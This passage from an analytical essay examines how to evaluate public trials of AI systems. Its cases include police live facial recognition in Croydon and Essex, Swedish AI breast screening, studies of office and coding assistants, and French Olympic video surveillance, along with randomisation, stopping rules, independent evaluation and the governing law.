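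With ten crimes expected per town on each date, six pairs of towns supply 60 expected crimes per arm, so the trial needs 25 dates to detect a 10% fall. But crimes often come in clusters, for instance when one gang robs several people in an evening. If the variance of daily counts is 1.5 times what it would be for independent events, the trial needs about 2,240 crimes per arm, which takes 38 dates.

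Running this trial on 25 dates in each of 12 towns would take 300 police operations, half of them with the cameras on, compared with 24 in Croydon. The railway pilot in London cost roughly £18,000 per deployment. At that price the trial would cost over £5 million, though operations with the cameras off should be cheaper. A force that can't afford this could still choose its dates at random in a single town. With 24 camera days, 24 comparison days and ten crimes a day, it could detect a fall of about 25%. It should report that smaller effects remain unknown.

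Choosing the dates of Croydon's camera operations by lottery would have let the police learn from them without reducing the number of operations. Some people will object to sending officers out with the cameras switched off while wanted people walk past, but the cameras were off for almost 98% of the pilot anyway. Officers could still exempt a date on which they had intelligence about a particular danger, as long as they did so before the draw and left that date out of the analysis.

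Essex Police has already taken part in a similar trial of foot patrols. *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence* describes a randomised crossover trial in 20 small hot spots around Southend. Each hot spot was patrolled at some times and served as a comparison at others. Officers walked for 15 to 20 minutes per visit and carried satellite trackers, so the researchers knew whether each patrol had taken place. A facial recognition trial would need a similar record of when the cameras were working.

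A trial that draws dates by lot mainly measures same-day effects. If an arrest on Tuesday prevents a theft on Thursday, when the cameras are off, the trial will underestimate the total effect, as the body-camera trials may have done. To measure lasting effects, a trial has to assign whole towns by lot for months at a time, which requires many towns. Suppose crime in a typical town centre changes by about 10% in either direction from one year to the next for unrelated reasons (a standard deviation of 10%). The trial would then need about 16 towns with cameras and 16 without to detect a 10% fall reliably. On the same assumption, about one town in seven would see a fall as large as Croydon's without any cameras.

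### Breast screening in Sweden

A public trial of AI in breast screening in Sweden met these standards on a large scale. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, which is standard practice. In the other group, software first gave the images a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the whole reading process, including how radiologists responded to the software.

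The researchers also had a way to count misses. If a woman's screening result is clear but doctors diagnose breast cancer before her next appointment, the case counts as an *interval cancer*. Some of these tumours were already visible at screening and others grew later, but the lottery makes both kinds equally likely in the two groups. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

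| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers decided before the trial that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed. The trial showed that clinics could cut the number of readings by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers, and false alarms were no more common. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes zero change.

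The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest may be dangerous tumours that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Tracking later screening rounds and deaths will provide better evidence. The trial also tested one product in one country's screening programme, and a clinic with less experienced radiologists might get different results.

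### Do office assistants save time?

Many trials of office software rely on users' estimates of how much time they saved. In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. But they had to estimate how long their work would have taken without the assistant, and people who liked it may have been more willing to answer.

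The Department for Business and Trade examined its own use of Copilot over the same months and also observed people doing set tasks. Users were generally satisfied and reported saving time on written work. In the observed tasks, people using Copilot made presentations faster but to a lower standard, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Few people took part in the observed tasks, so those results are only suggestive, but they show why a trial should measure quality as well as speed.

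METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found a wider gap between estimates and measurements in 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured times were 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

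The finding applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their projects thoroughly. METR began a larger experiment later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, and the interval again included zero. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so neither study shows how much time they save today.

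Another problem with the second experiment was that many programmers depended on AI so much that they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought its estimates were likely too low. This problem will get worse as the software improves. The police officers in Minneapolis could leave cases out of the lottery in much the same way. A company can reduce the problem by taking tasks straight from its normal work queue and assigning them by lot before any programmer sees them. But the programmers will still be used to working with AI, so the best time to run such a trial is before everyone has the software.

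## Who should evaluate a trial, and what access do they need?

Even a randomised trial can mislead if its sponsor controls the figures. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police ran the pilot, counted the arrests and announced the results, and it also wanted to install more cameras. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but outsiders can't check most of them. Sponsors often respond to this worry by calling an evaluation "independent", a word with several meanings. It is more useful to ask five separate questions:

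- Who pays the evaluators, and do they hope for more work from the same client?
- Who picks the question? A police force that asks only about accuracy won't learn whether crime fell.
- Who holds the raw data? Evaluators who receive only totals have to trust whoever added them up.
- Who may publish, and can the sponsor delay or change the text?
- Who decides what happens next, and must they wait for the results?

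### Essex University's researchers in London

Fussey and Murray say that the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science, funded their study of the London trials. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) called it the first "independently-funded academic report" on a British force's use of the technology, but Thompson wrote that the Metropolitan Police had attacked a report "it commissioned". The police paid for the deployments but not for the research. They agreed a schedule with the researchers and gave them access, which may explain the confusion.

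Fussey, the sociologist, observed the trial, while Murray, the lawyer, examined the force's legal documents. Fussey attended the briefings before all six deployments, the debriefings afterwards and several planning meetings. He watched officers in the control room argue over alerts and spoke to the teams who stopped people in the street. The force never refused the researchers' requests to speak to its staff. Because the deployments took place over eight months, he could also ask follow-up questions. A computer log could have recorded that operators rejected 16 alerts, but not that an officer had run out to make a stop while colleagues were still debating the match.

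The researchers started only after the fourth deployment, so they couldn't examine in detail why the force had chosen to test the system on the public. Officers may also have taken more care because a researcher was watching.

Fussey and Murray also checked the police's claims about oversight. In its documents and on its website, the force named three public bodies as monitoring and regulating its use of facial recognition. One was the Biometrics Commissioner, whose office told the researchers that this was not part of its legal remit. The researchers learned this in one meeting, and any evaluator can ask the named overseers to confirm their role.

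The researchers kept control of their text, and the force did not use its right of reply. But after the report was published, Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball told The Register (2019) that the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" and maintained that the pilot had a legal basis.

The police were entitled to disagree, but readers would have learned more if their replies had been printed beside the disputed findings. An access agreement could give the sponsor four weeks to reply and require the evaluators to publish the reply in full, while giving the sponsor no power to alter or delay the report.

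Outside funding doesn't make researchers neutral. Fussey and Murray, who belonged to a human rights project, concentrated on human rights law and police practice. Someone from a crime research institute might have focused on different questions during the same six days. The report includes a table of what happened after each alert, so readers can use the numbers even if they don't share Fussey and Murray's views.

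The police force had no duty to act on the findings. The researchers wanted all live trials to stop until the police addressed their concerns, but six months later the force announced that it would use facial recognition permanently. According to the University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns*, however, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner drew heavily on the researchers' legal analysis when advising the Court of Appeal on whether police could lawfully use the technology.

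### Two studies for one police force

The National Physical Laboratory usually works for a client who sets a technical question. Essex Police first commissioned the Cambridge study, which found that the system recognised some groups more readily than others. The Home Office then recommended that the force ask the laboratory which threshold would minimise this bias, according to minutes published by ecda, the county's data partnership.

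The laboratory's staff are well equipped to answer such a question, but the question presupposes that the system will stay in use. Choosing a threshold also cannot show whether deployments reduce crime, which the Cambridge researchers had examined too.

Police forces are repeat customers of the laboratory, which also helped the Metropolitan Police produce its 2020 evaluation. These ties are a reason for some caution, but the laboratory publishes its sample sizes and standard errors, so readers can see that its data don't fully support the claim of equal treatment. They couldn't check this in a study that had no ties to the police but published only a headline percentage. I think detailed publication protects readers better than an independent funder does.

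If a police force hires a second team after an unwelcome result, people may suspect that it wants a more favorable one. The force can reduce that suspicion by publishing the first study before the second begins and by stating in advance how it will handle a disagreement. The Essex ethics committee told the police not to ignore either study, and suggested a joint meeting. The teams could explain the difference there if they brought their records of individual passes, agreed on which passes counted, and ran each other's analysis on their own data.

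The police planned to ask their national lead on the technology how to proceed. A senior officer can choose between two policies but can't tell from two summaries why the measurements differ.

The minutes also show the risk of hearing about research second-hand. They record that the supplier had adjusted the software "to reduce the rate of TPIR", which would literally mean finding fewer wanted people. The police presumably meant a smaller difference between groups. The list of attendees includes two police officers but nobody from Cambridge or the laboratory to correct this.

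### A committee set up by law in France

A French law of May 2023 authorized a trial of AI video surveillance and required an evaluation, for which the government created a special committee. The law allowed the police and transport operators to test software that scans security camera footage for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, overcrowding, fires and people entering forbidden areas, but it banned facial recognition. The trial covered the 2024 Olympics and other large events until March 2025.

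According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the committee had a chair and 13 seats for independent members. These members included four members of parliament, experts chosen by the data protection authority and the Academy of Technologies, and the mayor of a town that had not taken part. Another ten seats went to the police, the transport operators and other bodies involved. One of these ten members was the interior ministry official who chaired the experiment's steering committee. According to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the interior minister appointed the evaluation committee's chair.

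| | Essex University in London | Committee in France |
|---|---|---|
| Money or appointment | A research council paid | A government decree fixed the seats |
| Question | Human rights, governance and police practice | Technical performance, operational effects, civil liberties and public opinion |
| Raw data | Police records, plus the researchers' own observations | Figures from the users, plus site visits |
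| Publication | The researchers published | The government had to send the report to parliament |
| Next decision | The police | Parliament |

The committee's members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games. They questioned camera operators, software companies and civil liberties groups, and read the users' report on each test. But the Paris police did not tell them in time about some Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles. The committee did not settle its protocol until 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, when the users had already carried out about 15 tests.

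The biggest gap was in counting misses. The committee repeatedly asked the users to check samples of video for events that the software had overlooked, but they did so only occasionally. At the Olympic rowing venue, for example, the software had spotted two police patrols in a restricted area. Nobody had checked whether it had missed any others until the committee asked. (It hadn't.)

The committee also wanted staff to stage events, for instance by leaving a bag unattended. SNCF, the national railway, told the Sénat that it had planned to measure the share of events detected, but the conditions and the tight schedule had prevented it. A small test would have helped. If staff had left 60 suitcases in various stations and the software had detected 45, they would have known the detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. A colleague standing out of the camera's view could have reassured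 worried passengers.

The committee found that the software detected intrusions, overcrowding and movement in the wrong direction fairly well, but detected fires and people who had fallen very poorly. Its figures for abandoned objects show why evaluators need to see individual alerts. Of the 270 abandoned-object alerts at SNCF, 168 were false. The other 102 were technically correct, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment, leaving only 21 that mattered to security staff. SNCF could therefore have reported a precision of 38% or 8%, depending on whether it counted the cleaning-equipment alerts as correct.

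The software led to few interventions. The Sénat's report lists one by the Paris police, seven by SNCF and "a few" by RATP, the Paris transport operator, although the experiment involved about 800 cameras and cost roughly €0.9 million. The committee called the operational benefit "limited but real". It attributed part of the disappointing result to the huge police presence during the Games, which left the software little to add. It recommended neither ending nor extending the experiment, because it considered that a political choice.

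### Politicians who did not wait

Politicians on both sides acted before the report came out. In October 2024, three months earlier, Prime Minister Michel Barnier announced that the government would extend the Olympic approach more widely, according to Jacobin's *France Wants to Make Olympics-Style Surveillance Permanent* (2024). That same month, Molac and Froger (2024), in *Amendement n° II-CL87*, proposed cutting €8 million from the interior ministry's budget to end the use of the software, and the lower house's law committee adopted the amendment.

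After the report came out, the Sénat's rapporteurs concluded that the results were too weak to justify either keeping or dropping the system. They recommended a longer experiment and a legal guarantee of the evaluation committee's independence. In a report, the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also considered it too early to judge the software and favoured an extension.

The government then put a two-year extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In December 2025, Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it with *Amendement n° CL7* but failed. Negotiators from both houses later agreed on the article, according to the Sénat. Meanwhile, the rapporteur of another bill in the Assemblée nationale presented the use of similar software in shops as a continuation of the Olympic work.

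Extending an inconclusive trial is reasonable if the next round measures what the first one missed. The Sénat's rapporteurs, like the committee, regretted the lack of staged tests, but none of their five recommendations on the software requires such tests. They wanted users to have more say in how the committee measures performance. Users know what is practical, but they also supplied the figures and wanted to keep the software, so they shouldn't be able to veto a test.

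The most useful safeguard may have been an early commitment to publish. In March 2023, before the law had passed, Belluco, Regol and colleagues persuaded a parliamentary committee to require that the evaluation be published online (*Amendement n° CL201*, 2023). Nobody yet knew whether the results would be embarrassing.

### What records does an evaluator need?

The French law required the software to log every alert automatically. Such a log is essential, but it doesn't record what staff did next or what the software missed. For a facial recognition trial, evaluators need at least the following:

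| Record | What evaluators can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every alert, with its time, camera and similarity score | The totals, repeat alerts and the effect of a higher threshold |
| Threshold and software version, with the date of every change | Whether two days' results describe the same system |
| Size of each watchlist, reasons for inclusion and age of the photographs | Whether the list fits the trial's purpose and how many false alerts to expect |
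| The operator's decision on each alert | What human judgement adds |
| Every stop and its outcome, including people whom officers let go | Precision and the number of wrongful stops |
| All planned deployments, including any that the force cancelled or cut short | Whether the force reported only its good days |

Evaluators also need the right to send seeded participants past the cameras without telling the operators when. Otherwise, operators may watch the screen more closely than usual during the test.

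Individual records help settle disputes over totals. The Sénat's report, for instance, puts intrusions at 80% and overcrowding at 15% of RATP's alerts during the Olympics, but gives their combined share as 91%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and anyone with the alert log could find out which.

A log of alerts can't show what a lower threshold would have done, because it leaves out faces that scored just below the threshold in use. To find out, evaluators need either the best score for every face or a recording they can replay. The London system discarded the templates of people who did not match and kept the others for 30 days, so the police force would have had to arrange before the trial to keep the scores or a recording.

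### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Police forces have legitimate reasons not to release all these records to the public, but few of those reasons justify withholding them from evaluators. Evaluators don't need names to connect an alert with the stop that followed, because a police data officer can replace each name with a random code. The evaluators can then compare a sample of the coded entries with the original records in a secure room at the police station, to check that nobody has left out inconvenient cases. Once the evaluators have linked the records, the officer destroys the list that connects codes with names.

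Even a coded log can reveal who somebody is. If an entry shows that officers stopped a 15-year-old boy in Romford on a particular afternoon, his neighbours might recognise him. The public version should therefore give broader age groups and longer periods, while the evaluators work with the exact entries.

The French transport operators SNCF and RATP have shown that such precautions are practical. SNCF had outside contractors sign confidentiality agreements and a visitor register, and RATP kept the test system separate from its normal video network. Evaluators could work under the same rules.

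Security is a strong reason to withhold the names on a watchlist, plans for future covert operations and the exact position of blind spots. It is a much weaker reason to withhold last year's threshold or the number of people officers stopped by mistake. A police force can black out sensitive details or publish them later. The evaluators should state how many passages the force removed and why, so that a regulator can challenge redactions that only save the force from embarrassment.

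An evaluation can measure accuracy without exposing the trade secrets that suppliers may want to protect. The National Physical Laboratory did so without seeing any source code, and a log of scores doesn't reveal how the software calculates them. A contract that forbids publishing test results is a bigger obstacle, so the buyer has to get the right to publish before signing. The French law went further and required outside suppliers to provide full technical documentation and to declare their interests over the previous five years.

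Researchers who rely on an invitation can lose their access if the sponsor dislikes their questions. A regulator with inspection powers doesn't have this problem. The French data protection authority carried out six inspections during the Olympic period and three afterwards. However, its inspectors checked whether the experiment complied with the law, not how many events the software missed.

### What Croydon's press releases leave out

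The Metropolitan Police announced favourable results from its Croydon pilot in May 2026 and used them in June to argue for more cameras. By June, it had not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). When Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, filed a freedom of information request, the force replied that its annual report on facial recognition, due "around October 2026", would include information on the project. British law allows public bodies to withhold material they already plan to publish, but the delay meant that the public heard the force's conclusion months before it was due to see the evidence.

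The force deserves some credit for publishing a list of its deployments, with the number of faces, the number of alerts and the size of the watchlist. Outsiders can use the list to roughly check a claim about false alerts. They can't check the 10.5% fall in crime without monthly offence counts, the area's boundaries and figures for similar town centres. An annual report would need to include all three.

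Even the number of arrests is hard to confirm. The force announced about 100 arrests from the pilot in January and 173 by the end of March, which implies roughly 70 in between. But Statewatch reports 44 arrests across London in the first four months of 2026. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same kind of arrest. A table of arrests at each deployment would show where the discrepancy comes from.

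The more detailed breakdown in the force's previous annual report enabled campaigners to point out that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, as Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) reports. That was eight of the year's ten false alerts. Even if half of all passers-by had been Black, far more than London's average, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time.

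The software may be more likely to confuse Black faces, or the watchlists may have contained many Black people, which would give Black passers-by more chances of accidentally resembling someone on them. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need the ethnic make-up of each watchlist and an estimate of the ethnic make-up of the people who walked past the cameras.

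## When should a trial stop, continue or expand?

In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police argued for more cameras before it had published its evaluation of the Croydon pilot. In a *staged deployment*, by contrast, the sponsor expands in steps and may take each one only if the results of the previous step meet a standard the sponsor wrote down beforehand. Engineers call the decision point before each new step a gate.

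### From stored video to the street

For live facial recognition, the stages and gates might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Evaluators run the software on video of people they know | TPIR above 80% and FPIR below 1 in 10,000, at the planned threshold and watchlist size |
| Silent running | The system scans a real street, but nobody acts on its alerts | It keeps up with the crowd, and operators can review every alert |
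| Seeded participants | Recruited people walk down that street | TPIR within 10 points of the result on stored data |
| Limited live use | Officers respond to alerts on a fixed number of days | At most 5% of stops are of the wrong person |
| Randomised expansion | A lottery decides which towns or dates get the system | A benefit large enough to justify the cost and intrusion |
| Routine use | The force uses the system wherever it is lawful | Regular retests, with a return to an earlier stage if they fail |

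The numbers are only examples. By these standards, the software used in Essex would have passed the first gate and failed the third, because it recognised people on 89% of passes in the laboratory but only about half in Chelmsford.

The stages are ordered by how much harm an error can do. A false alert on stored video affects nobody, but during live use it can lead officers to detain an innocent person. Silent running shows how many alerts a street produces and whether the computer in the van can handle the crowd. Evaluators can't verify alerts about strangers at this stage, so it makes sense to send the seeded participants through on the same days. The cameras still scan everyone, so the force already needs a legal basis.

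The randomised stage is the only one that tests whether the system is worth having, since the first four test whether it works. Police forces tend to skip that stage, as the Metropolitan Police did when it went from using cameras in Croydon to planning them in the West End.

Gates can delay a useful system and leave wanted people free for longer, but the early stages are quick. The National Physical Laboratory collected its footage in five days, and a seeded test takes about as long. Randomised expansion needn't cause much delay either, since half of the towns or dates get the system straight away. Cost is a bigger problem for a small force, which could share a trial with other forces that use the same product.

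### When should a trial end early?

A *stopping rule* states in advance which results will pause or end a trial. The reason may be harm, a lack of useful results, or a benefit so clear that there is no point in continuing.

Suppose a police force accepts that 5% of its stops will be of the wrong person. It could pause the trial as soon as three of the first 20 stops are wrong. This rule has about an 8% chance of pausing the trial needlessly if the true rate is 5%, and a 79% chance of pausing it if the true rate is 20%. It would have paused the London trials at Stratford in June 2018, where all four stops were of the wrong person.

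A rule for pausing a trial over harm doesn't need to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, because a needless pause delays the trial by only a few weeks. Some events, such as an injury during a wrongful stop, should halt a trial the first time they happen. The rule also has to state who can order the pause and what must be true before the trial restarts. Otherwise, the force will decide this under pressure to resume.

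The railway pilot in London could have used a rule for stopping if it produced no useful results. If British Transport Police had agreed to stop after scanning 100,000 faces without a correct alert, it would have saved most of the £320,786 it spent scanning 500,000.

Rules for stopping early because of success need more care. Suppose a force checks every month whether crime has fallen and plans to announce success the first time the *p*-value drops below 0.05. Each check gives luck another chance. If the cameras have no effect at all, the probability of a false success grows as follows:

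| Checks during the trial | Chance of a false success | *p*-value to require at each check instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

(These figures assume that the same amount of new data arrives between checks. Ten separate trials would produce at least one false success 40% of the time, but ten checks of one trial share much of their data.)

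The last column shows the stricter limit that the statistician Stuart Pocock calculated to keep the total risk at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very strict and relax later. With five checks, the *p*-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first and 0.041 at the last. These limits suit public trials better because early results are the least reliable and the final test becomes only slightly harder to pass. Even with such a rule, a trial that stops early for success tends to overestimate the benefit, because chance results in its favor make stopping more likely.

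### When does old evidence expire?

The evidence that opens a gate applies to a particular combination of software, cameras, threshold and watchlist. If the force changes one of these, it may have to repeat an earlier stage:

| Change | Effect on the evidence | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Both error rates change | Recalculate them, if the evaluators kept the scores |
| Longer watchlist | False alerts rise roughly in proportion | Rescale the FPIR, then replay stored video |
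| Older or poorer photographs | The TPIR may fall | Repeat the seeded test with such photographs |
| New cameras or a new place | The TPIR may rise or fall | One or more days with seeded participants |
| New software | Both error rates and the meaning of the threshold change | Replay stored video, then repeat the seeded test |

A police force could start with an acceptable system and make it unacceptable by adding faces to its watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight's software not equitable at threshold 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, partly because the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000. With a tenth as many images, that rate would be about a tenth as high and might be acceptable.

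Thresholds don't carry over between products, because each company's software calculates scores differently. A score of 0.6 from NEC's software and a 0.6 from Corsight's can mean quite different degrees of resemblance.

### What did Essex Police know before it started?

Essex Police relied on figures for NEC's facial recognition software when it introduced Corsight's. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, the force's original equality assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" because a laboratory had found NEC's error rates equitable at that level. The force has instead used 0.55 since August 2024. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who studied the London trials, called the assessment "clearly inadequate".

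The force did have some evidence about Corsight. In a later version of the *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, cites 2022 NIST results that the supplier provided. The false match rates were 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for White women, and he presents the small difference of 0.0006 as a sign of fairness. But the ratio matters more, and the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for White women. Computer Weekly found a hundredfold gap in NIST's data between West African women and Eastern European men.

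NIST's figures also come from comparing pairs of pictures, not from searching a watchlist. At 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons, a list of 2,000 faces would produce an average of two false matches for every passer-by, which would be unworkable for any police force. The laboratory's later results imply a rate about 100,000 times lower at threshold 55, so NIST's test provides little evidence about fairness in the conditions the police use.

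In July 2024, the force ran a two-day acceptance test with its own officers and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. This was likely, because the laboratory's figures imply about one false alert in 8,300 passes at that threshold with a list of 1,800. The force sensibly chose the stricter setting of 55 for live use, but it told Big Brother Watch that, as of 16 January 2025, it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing.

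The system showed an early sign of missing people. After the first false alert, in Southend on 19 October 2024, staff replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40. Jennings reports that the software then flagged four more people, who appeared to be on the watchlist. The live system had correctly flagged four, so it had recognised perhaps half of the eight wanted people. Eight unconfirmed cases are weak evidence, but the Cambridge researchers measured almost the same rate four months later, with 188 actors.

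### Why did the force pause?

Essex Police made its last deployment before the pause on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published an audit. The stated reasons differ:

| Account | Reason for the pause |
|---|---|
| Jennings | Three false alerts in nine days, and also the Cambridge findings |
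| Essex Police | The Cambridge findings |
| ICO | "Potential accuracy and bias risks" that the force had identified |
| Biometric Update | The ICO's audit |

The audit is the least likely explanation for Essex Police's pause in using live facial recognition. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused before the audit, which took place in November according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Biometric Update took its account from a company announcement.

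The other two reasons are compatible. Essex Police received the Cambridge report three months before the laboratory's, and ecda's minutes show that it had both sets of results by early December, so the Cambridge report must have arrived by about early September. The false alerts probably triggered the pause, and the Cambridge findings, which arrived at around the same time, then prolonged it.

The three false alerts had different causes. On 18 August, the system accepted a tiny 1.9-kilobyte picture that it should have rejected. The force had blamed the Southend error on a similar thumbnail and told Computer Weekly in May that it had resolved the problem. On 23 August, the picture was of reasonable quality and the score was 55.19, only just above the threshold. On 26 August, the system matched a side view of a missing child to somebody else with a score of 75.46, so no plausible threshold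 would have prevented the alert.

The three false alerts in nine days are weak statistical evidence of a fault. Suppose the force carried out nine deployments in those days, all with similar crowds. If the year's four false alerts had fallen at random among its 76 deployments, the chance of at least three falling within some run of nine deployments would be about 13%. The chance of at least three falling in the last nine would be only about 0.6%, but that figure applies only if someone had picked those days in advance, and nobody had. Pausing was still sensible, because the first of the three alerts showed that an earlier repair had failed.

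### On what evidence did it resume?

The ICO said in its audit that the force had to "reduce the risks" before deploying again, Computer Weekly reports. Corsight said it had changed the algorithm to reduce the difference between groups. The system also began to ignore faces on camera less than 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and to reject watchlist pictures with faces under 100 pixels.

Essex Police then justified resuming by citing the laboratory's finding of no significant bias, the supplier's improvements, and a review that found no disparity in earlier alerts, stops and arrests. The force kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor had recommended going no higher, because the software would miss more offenders, and not going below 50 without an exceptional need.

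Its account mentions no independent test of the updated software. The laboratory's test was due to take place in summer 2025, so it may have used the version that the supplier then changed. The results since April 2026 suggest that the system, or the way officers use it, is now quite different:

| | August 2024 to August 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
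| Alerts | 350 | 173 |
| Alerts per 100,000 faces | 14 | 49 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |
| Arrests per deployment | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Jennings gives the first set of figures and Biometric Update the second. The four false alerts therefore came from about 2.6 million faces, not the 108,000 that the force quotes elsewhere. Alerts per face more than tripled. The software may recognise more people, but the system may also count fewer distant faces because of the new size limit, and the watchlists and locations may have changed. A day with seeded participants would show whether the TPIR has improved and whether it still differs between groups.

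The force has now introduced quarterly reviews of alerts and arrests, but these can't show whom the algorithm missed. Officers told the county's ethics committee that they couldn't determine this, according to ecda. The committee recommended planning regular tests, and the ICO wants every police force to test routinely for bias.

### Did the gate work in Essex?

There is a good case that Essex Police acted responsibly. It commissioned a study that might embarrass it, and when problems emerged it stopped using the system on the streets for more than seven months, without a court order. It then took advice from a second laboratory, a scientific adviser and an ethics committee. Many organisations would have disputed the findings and kept the system running.

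Big Brother Watch, a critic of the deployments, said that its warnings had "been borne out, but only after 2.5 million people" had been scanned. That figure counts scans, so the number of people was probably lower. The Cambridge researchers tested the system in February 2025, about six months after regular use began, and deployments continued until late August.

Jennings replies that there was no agreed national standard and, until very recently, no approved or mandatory test. But the force could have asked the laboratory to run Corsight's software on its 2022 footage before the first deployment.

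Judging by the laboratory's later results, the system would probably have passed a test on stored video alone. Only the test with actors on a street in Chelmsford showed how many people it was missing. The force was right to stop, but it had skipped the stage most likely to expose the problem, and it resumed without repeating that stage.

### What does British law require?

The closest thing Britain has to a legal condition for continuing or expanding a trial comes from *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the force's facial recognition cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, that its data protection assessment was inadequate,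 and that it had not met its equality duty.

That duty is about process. The court found that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. According to a passage of the ruling quoted by Computer Weekly, public bodies must take reasonable steps to "make enquiries about what may not yet be known". The force had not checked for bias itself or had anyone independent do so, and the court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse. A force that relies on its supplier's figures, or on tests of a rival product, is therefore taking a legal risk. But the court set no sample size, error rate or deadline.

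The Court of Appeal accepted that police policies could in principle provide a legal basis without a new statute. In *Thompson* (April 2026), the High Court judged only whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was lawful, so a force can win such a case without showing that its cameras reduce crime. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that the High Court repeatedly declined to consider how the police might use facial recognition in future.

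The College of Policing's limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces is guidance, although Essex Police calls it a "national requirement" and Jennings calls it a legal one. It is too loose to work as a stopping rule. At Essex's average of 34,000 faces per deployment before the pause, it would allow 34 false alerts a day. The force paused after three false alerts in nine days, when the limit would have allowed about 300. There is no equivalent limit for missed suspects.

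Parliament may soon replace some of this. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announced independent testing for bias, a statutory code and a new watchdog. The watchdog would be able to ask a court for an injunction against a police force that broke the rules. Forces would be allowed to use the technology only where officers believed wanted people might be present.

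The plan leaves a gap at the randomised stage because it requires tests for bias but doesn't mention any test of whether deployments reduce crime. The announcement cites Croydon's 10.5% fall as part of a "proven track record". William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asks in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who will determine whether each application works and is acceptable. When he wrote, on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

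The Home Office announced an increase from 10 camera vans to 50 in January 2026, nearly three weeks before the public consultation closed. Existing checks remain uneven. The ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces it had audited, and accuracy and bias checks were among the areas that needed improvement, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

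Fixed numbers in a statute would soon become outdated as the software changed. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting the general rules and safeguards in primary legislation and the details in secondary rules, which ministers can update more easily. Parliament could then require seeded tests and a comparison group, and leave the error rates and sample sizes to the secondary rules.

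### Permission for pilots in Europe and the United States

Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation must get a national supervisory authority to approve its plan before testing a high-risk system in the real world. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the organisers can extend it by another six if they explain why. After a serious incident, they must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until they have. The authority can also inspect without warning.

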